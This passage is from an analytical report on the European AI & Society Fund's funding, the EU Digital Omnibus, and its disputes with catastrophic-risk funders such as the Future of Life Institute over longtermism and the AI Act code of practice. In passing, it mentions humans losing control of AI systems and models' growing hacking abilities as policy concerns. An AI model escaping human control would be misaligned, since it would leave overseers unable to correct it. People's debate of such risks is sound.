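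Fundraising went better, and in 2026 the European AI & Society Fund announced that it had reached its target. Partners had pledged over €4 million when the Fund launched the campaign in June 2024, and a later notice gave a total of more than €5 million.

That does not mean the Fund carried out the €10 million plan. *Launching our new Build & Breakthrough initiatives to meet the AI challenge* promised at least €10 million for Breakthrough on top of the Fund's existing funding. The 2026 announcement described the money more broadly, as supporting grants, field building, fundraising and joint strategy. The Breakthrough awards in the table add up to €3.22 million, and adding the whole €2 million narrative programme brings the total to a little over half of the original plan. The rest may have paid for core grants or staff, or may not have been assigned to a programme yet. The Fund had also planned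 to count grants that other foundations made directly in line with its strategy. Any of these would be a reasonable use of the money, but a donor who gave because of the four programmes might want to know how the rest was used.

### The Digital Omnibus

In its 2024 plan, the Fund assumed that Europe's new laws would stay in place long enough for civil society to use them. In autumn 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a single package that would amend several of them, including the AI Act and the GDPR. Its stated aim was to simplify the rules.

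According to Warso and Keseru, the package's provisions on AI would narrow some categories of high-risk systems and give companies more time to comply. They trace the reversal to a report in which Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, treated the burden of regulation as an obstacle to competing with the United States and China. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funders' briefing* argues that the package removes protections against high-risk uses of AI and creates legal uncertainty for business by changing laws that the EU has only just passed.

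The amendments were not yet law in the spring of 2026. HumanXAI's *Daily Brief* (2026) reported on 1 May that negotiators had given up after twelve hours without agreement. They may have reached a deal since.

Even as a proposal, the Omnibus changed what the Fund's grantees do. A group cannot plan a complaint about a high-risk system with much confidence if the system may soon no longer count as high-risk, so grantees put some of their effort into defending the text of the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's €80,000 grant for 2026-27 covers both the implementation of the Act and the effects of the Omnibus. The Fund held a briefing for other foundations in February 2026 and encouraged alliances with climate and labour groups, whose own protections face similar cuts.

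Core funding made this shift easier, but people who spend a year defending a clause they won in 2023 have less time for new work. By June 2026 the European AI & Society Fund had invited civil society leaders to a retreat to rethink their strategy, admitting in its notice of the event that "old tactics are not cutting it".

The Omnibus also complicates the Fund's argument about corporate power, because EU leaders accept much of that argument. They too think computing capacity is scarce and Europe depends too heavily on American companies, but they have concluded that Europe should regulate less and build more. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, ten times the target it had set in 2018. Companies and investors pledged €150 billion of this, and Warso and Keseru warn that such headline figures often mix actual spending with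 promises.

For the Fund, this is both an opportunity and a risk. Politicians who worry about dependence may listen to groups that want alternatives to the dominant firms. But the fellows' findings include a warning that "sovereign AI" projects could channel public money into structures that strengthen those firms. A data centre in France that used American chips and an American company's cloud software, for example, would still rely on American suppliers. Contract terms, such as who owns the equipment and whether customers can leave, will determine whether the new spending reduces dependence, and the public can see far less of those terms than of a draft law.

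### Data centres, jobs and young people

For its 2026-30 strategy, the Fund said it would explore grants in three areas where people feel AI's effects most: climate, labour and the "social fabric". The three themes of its €2 million narrative programme, Building Narrative Power, roughly match these areas.

The programme grew out of research the Fund did with Luminate and the Future Narratives Lab, using interviews, roundtables and a survey. Civil society groups were keen to do this kind of work and believed legal victories might not last unless public beliefs changed. But they lacked money and staff with the right skills, and grants that required quick, measurable results pushed them towards other work.

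The greatest obstacle they named was "the lack of an articulated alternative vision for AI". Groups had concentrated on harms and criticism, which left them without anything to work towards and, they thought, encouraged fatalism. The finding deserves some weight because they were describing their own field. It also reflects on the Fund, because New Political Thinking, the programme meant to produce a positive agenda, had received a smaller share of its planned budget than the only other programme that had made awards. Better communication will not make up for the missing vision unless somebody also works out what the alternative is.

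Data centres are the most promising of the three themes because they connect the abstract argument about computing capacity to a particular place. They are also one of the few parts of the AI industry that usually need local permission. The Fund expects €176 billion of investment in European data centres over five years and says that developers often put them in the poorest neighbourhoods. It wants grantees to help communities move from "a strategy of resistance to one of engagement", so that they can shape the expansion. Engagement may win better terms on water, pollution or grid access, but it will appeal less to residents who do not want a data centre at all. A well-run site with local support could also leave its owner's market power unchanged.

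The Fund wants to turn general anxiety about jobs into demands about the quality of work, including autonomy and dignity, as well as the number of jobs. It also hopes to widen the debate about young people, which has centred on social media bans, to include AI in education, friendships and careers. It picked all three themes because opinion research suggested the public already cared about them, and it describes this as an assumption to test.

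According to *Building Narrative Power*, the European AI & Society Fund will award at most 15 grants of up to €150,000 each. Applicants must test their messages on specific audiences, which should produce better evidence than a count of media appearances. The Fund is looking for organisations it does not already know, and has excluded any group that will receive another of its grants in 2027. Applicants from the UK and the Western Balkans are also ineligible, although the accountability programme had supported projects in the UK and Serbia.

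Applications closed on 31 August 2026, and the Fund planned to announce its decisions on 14 December. It does not appear to have announced any other grants since August. Its news page listed none in October, and the newest entries in its grantee database in November were the core grants from January. The narrative projects are due to start in February 2027 and must finish by September 2028. The Fund tells applicants not to count on an extension, even though its own research found short-term funding was one reason the field had done so little of this work.

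## How the Fund's view compares with catastrophic-risk philanthropy in Brussels

Some of the other philanthropists who fund AI policy work in Brussels worry mainly about catastrophic risk. This is the risk of very large-scale harm, for example from a mass-casualty attack planned with AI or from humans losing control of AI systems. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or never recovers.

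Many of these funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who think improving the far future is among the most important moral aims because far more people may live then than are alive today. Strong longtermists think an action's effects on the far future matter more than its effects now. A person can fear an AI catastrophe without accepting any of this, since a disaster in the next few years would kill people who are already alive.

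### The funders and the groups they support

The best-known of these organisations in Brussels is the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Max Tegmark of MIT founded in 2014. It opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, soon after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and had a team of three there, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico article. In *EU-KI-Gesetz* (Lobbyregister, 2024), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, the institute gave regulating general-purpose AI models as its only aim for the Act.

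Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is mainly a grantmaker. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) puts its spending on AI safety research at $336 million. It has also supported the Future of Life Institute on a small scale. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists four general grants between 2017 and 2020, totalling $626,000.

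Several smaller groups do policy work in Europe with money from this field:

- **The Future Society** works on AI governance in the United States and Europe. It received $365,000 in general support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025).
- **The Talos Network** runs a fellowship that starts people on careers in European AI policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a grant of $129,000.
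- **The Centre for Future Generations**, a Brussels think tank, has more mixed funding. CFG's *Our funding* names the Dreamery Foundation of its Dutch co-founder, Steven Schuurman, as a source of its seed money, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as a supporter of particular programmes.

The exact cost of this lobbying is unknown because non-commercial organisations have not had to declare a lobbying budget in the EU Transparency Register since September 2021. The Future Society's lobbying operation was small by Brussels standards. It had four lobbyists, equal to two full-time posts, and seven high-level meetings with the Commission, according to register data republished in LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024).

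### Sums and methods

| | European AI & Society Fund | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Rights, social justice and corporate power | Extreme, large-scale risks |
| Money in 2025 | €4.5m budget | $46.2m spent |
| Grants | €13.6m since 2020 | $26.7m in 2025 alone |
| Typical grantees | Disability, anti-racism and digital rights groups | AI safety laboratories, policy institutes and fellowships |
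| Method | Pays others to advocate | Lobbies and campaigns itself, and pays others |

According to its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, more than the Fund's entire budget for that year. The institute's total spending had also grown quickly from $17 million in 2024, a figure given in an earlier version of the page.

These totals exaggerate the difference in Brussels, because much of the institute's money goes elsewhere. Its largest grants in the 2023 report were $1.86 million to FAR AI, a safety research group, and $1.4 million for an Alignment Research Center team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Even so, The Future Society's grant was more than twice the €120,000 that European Digital Rights, which is central to the Fund's network, is receiving over two years.

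The Fund and catastrophic-risk funders both give core funding and try to build a field, but they expect different people to do the work. The Fund pays organisations of disabled people or migrants to learn about AI, while a programme such as Talos trains people who already want to work on AI policy and helps them find jobs in it. Talos's approach can quickly put expertise near officials, but it does little to bring in people whom a benefits system has wrongly turned down.

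### The Fund's complaint in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Three months later, in a review of funding for the field, the European AI & Society Fund criticised the institute and the money behind it. The Fund argued that a "flood of Silicon Valley money" into effective altruism had helped to spread the existential risk narrative. It also warned that many policymakers would mistake the institute's position for the "civil society view" and overlook groups that work on fundamental rights and social justice.

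Some evidence suggests that money helped spread the narrative. The Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and for "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community". In its annual report, the institute also counted more than 1,300 articles that mentioned it within six months. But prominent scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, advised on the letter, and it would be unfair to attribute their concern to donors' money.

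The Fund said that industry and influential academics already represented the views of the open letter's signatories well, and it was largely right. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the signatories included over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors within days.

The warning about confused policymakers is harder to assess because the Fund gave no example. Kai Zenner, who advised a member of the European Parliament on the AI Act, told Politico that the institute's staff were "rather pragmatic" and "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". He evidently knew what kind of group he was dealing with, but less specialised officials may not know.

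The institute also fits the usual definition of a civil society organisation, since it is a non-profit independent of government and business. The Fund's real objection is that the institute does not represent the people AI already harms. That is a fair point, but it does not mean the institute is misrepresenting itself, and nobody else in Brussels can claim to speak for all of civil society either.

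### Musk, Buterin and Luminate

The Fund also wrote that Elon Musk's foundation largely funded the institute, and it had reason to think so. In March 2023 ThePrint reported that the EU Transparency Register listed the Musk Foundation as the institute's main funder. The Star's *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) repeated the claim, but Reuters' version, under the same title, called the foundation only "a major donor".

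By then Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given the institute far more than Musk had. His 2021 gift of cryptocurrency was worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. The institute reported income of about $625,000 for 2023 and used Buterin's gift to cover the shortfall. On its finances page, the institute calls him "our largest donor by far" and describes Musk's contribution as seed funding for an early grant programme. The Fund's claim was therefore probably true of an earlier period but wrong when the Fund published it.

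The accounts confirm that the institute depends on very few sources of funding. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that a single donor provided 99% of its revenue in 2025, and that the institute received $45.2 million from the related Lightcone Foundation. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) names no other large donor.

Lightcone's money probably also came from Buterin, through the institute. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* records a $162.6 million grant from the institute to establish Lightcone. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, which must be wrong because the institute's audited grants for that year total $26.7 million. The transfer most likely happened in 2022, when Lightcone had revenue of $163.3 million, according to Siviq.

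If so, the institute is funded by an endowment held by a foundation whose board includes the institute's executive director. Unlike the European AI & Society Fund, it would then be protected from donors who change their minds, and it would rarely have to persuade an outside funder that its work is good. The institute has a five-member board, a conflict-of-interest policy and annual audits. One director, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has also been a donor. The Fund's more general complaint, that technology philanthropy tends to have "fewer governance mechanisms" than older foundations, has held up better than its claim about Musk.

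But the Fund takes technology money too. Luminate, which co-chairs its Steering Committee, was built on the fortune of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Granted AI reproduces endorsements of the Fund from two other partners with technology wealth, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative and the Hewlett Foundation. Mozilla, one of the Fund's founders, has long earned most of its income from a search agreement with Google. In 2023 the Fund called Luminate an exception, but only because it worked with established European foundations, which has no bearing on whether its money is more acceptable.

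The Fund could answer that a committee of 18 foundations limits the power of any one of them. This is a good answer, and it suggests that the objection should be to concentrated control over the money, regardless of who made it or in which industry.

### AlgorithmWatch's case against longtermism

AlgorithmWatch, one of the Fund's first grantees, published a fuller critique by Loi and colleagues in September 2025. Its arguments are AlgorithmWatch's rather than the Fund's, but it cites the Fund's 2023 review as evidence of effective altruism's growing influence, so the two sources are not independent.

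The first criticism is of technological determinism. If people assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with general cognitive abilities, is bound to arrive, they stop asking whether to build it and ask only how to make it safe. This is a reasonable criticism of some technology executives, but it does not fit the Future of Life Institute, which would not have asked companies to pause training larger models if it believed AGI was unstoppable.

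The next objection is false precision. Longtermists often multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. Suppose the future could contain ten trillion people and a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. By this calculation, the grant saves an expected ten million lives, more than almost any health programme could. Loi and colleagues point out that the probability is somebody's judgement about an unprecedented event, unlike the frequency of heads in many coin tosses. If the true probability is a thousand times smaller, so is the benefit, and no experiment can show which figure is right.

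This should make funders distrust their exact rankings, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The case for acting also doesn't depend on giving weight to trillions of future people. Coefficient Giving argues that AI could cause catastrophic harm "soon (e.g. in the next 15 years)", through deliberate misuse or loss of control. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive would be an expected loss of about 80 million people.

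Finally, Loi and colleagues object that longtermism is not politically neutral, though it appears to be because everyone opposes extinction. Longtermists weigh every harm against others, whereas many people think that rights limit what anyone may do for a larger benefit. On that view, a government may not let software discriminate against migrants, even if the savings would pay for safety research.

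This is the most important difference between the two kinds of philanthropy, and more data will not resolve it. But it matters less for grantmaking than for law. A foundation that funds safety research instead of a discrimination case has not violated anyone's rights, although it has still chosen whose problems come first.

AlgorithmWatch adds that longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. Loi and colleagues accept that someone would need to test whether longtermists neglect such routes. If this chain of events is plausible, some of the Fund's work also reduces catastrophic risk.

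### Does one danger distract from the other?

The Future of Life Institute replied to this kind of criticism in its 2023 answers about the pause letter. It listed discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and environmental damage among the harms that "merit work to solve". It said it had supported the AI Act and a proposed EU directive on AI liability, and that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

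The institute's lobbying is better evidence than its assurances. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but the final Act has them. According to Politico, the institute argued for such rules, while Google and Microsoft were on the losing side. The rules also help people outside the safety field. A small firm that builds hiring software on a large company's model needs to know the model's limits, and the Act requires the provider to disclose them.

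The institute also wanted a wider ban on manipulative AI, because the proposal covered only "subliminal" techniques. The final text also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Others wanted the same change, so the institute, like the Fund's grantees, cannot take all the credit.

Before the AI Act became law, however, the Future of Life Institute said on its website about the Act that it "works closely with leading AI developers" to prepare its policy positions. The institute accepts no donations from AI companies, but companies can also have influence in other ways.

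The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge of distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

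This is strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry about AI. People can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software. It is less informative about officials and foundations, because an official with one afternoon for meetings has to choose whom to see.

### The code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most powerful general-purpose AI models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice for these models, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists specific systemic risks and gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

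Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are close to Coefficient Giving's concerns about misuse and loss of control. Bengio, who had advised on the pause letter, chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the chapter.

The code gives risks to fundamental rights less weight. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on these rights, and the code tells companies to consider them when looking for further risks. But a company has to fully assess such a risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic, which it has little incentive to do. The Centre for Democracy & Technology's European office, which the Fund supports, objected during drafting that assessing risks to rights was becoming optional.

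There is a serious argument for the narrower list. The Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination does not require an advanced model. BOSCO, the Spanish program for electricity discounts, caused harm without one. It may make more sense to look for such harm where an employer or a ministry uses a system, as the Act's rules on high-risk uses require. The counterargument is that thousands of employers may build on the same model, so a bias in it would spread to all of them, and that the model's developer is best placed to find it.

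The code is the best support for the Fund's fear that catastrophic risk displaces other concerns. It does not prove that safety groups caused the displacement, because companies also had an interest in a short list of risks. But industry did not simply get its way, since Meta refused to sign the code, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### Forecasts that serve a company

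Another reason the Fund distrusts talk of very powerful AI is that such talk helps companies raise money. In January 2025 Miller quoted OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". She advised readers to treat such prophecies with caution and accused technology leaders of exaggerating AI's possibilities to win investment.

In 2026 the European AI & Society Fund wrote that Anthropic had "supercharged its valuation" while describing its Mythos model as dangerous enough to upend whole economies and security systems. The Fund presented this warning as one of the stories that give technology companies money and power, but did not say it was false.

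Findings from the UK AI Security Institute independently support the substance of the warning. The institute tests models from several companies and has found that the models' hacking abilities are improving quickly. It is a government body that sells no models, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate. The trend does not prove Anthropic's boldest claims about Mythos, but it makes them hard to dismiss as a sales pitch.

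These tests cover hacking, so they do not settle whether Altman was right about AGI. Miller was right that a company's forecast is poor evidence on its own, since the company profits if people believe it. But anyone who took her caution as a reason to expect slow progress would have been badly wrong. A warning that helps a company's share price can still be true, and the way to check is to have someone outside the company test the model.

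The distinction matters for the Fund's own cause because a system that can break into a company's network could also expose medical records or stop benefit payments, and people with little money would find it hardest to recover. If the Fund's grantees dismiss such dangers as marketing, they leave others to decide how governments respond.

### What both sides want from the law

Neither the Fund nor the catastrophic-risk funders trust companies to regulate themselves. After a dispute between an AI company and the American government in February 2026, Tegmark argued in a Future of Life Institute statement that people's protection should depend on law rather than on a company's own decisions. Both sides also want outsiders to examine AI systems, but the Fund's grantees usually want access for courts, researchers and the people affected, while safety groups concentrate on expert tests of the most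 powerful models.

The Fund and catastrophic-risk funders could cooperate on enforcement without agreeing about the risk of human extinction. Regulators need the power to demand documents, and enough skilled staff to understand them, whether they are investigating biased hiring software or checking whether a model can help to make a weapon. For general-purpose models, the same regulator, the Commission's AI Office, handles both kinds of risk.
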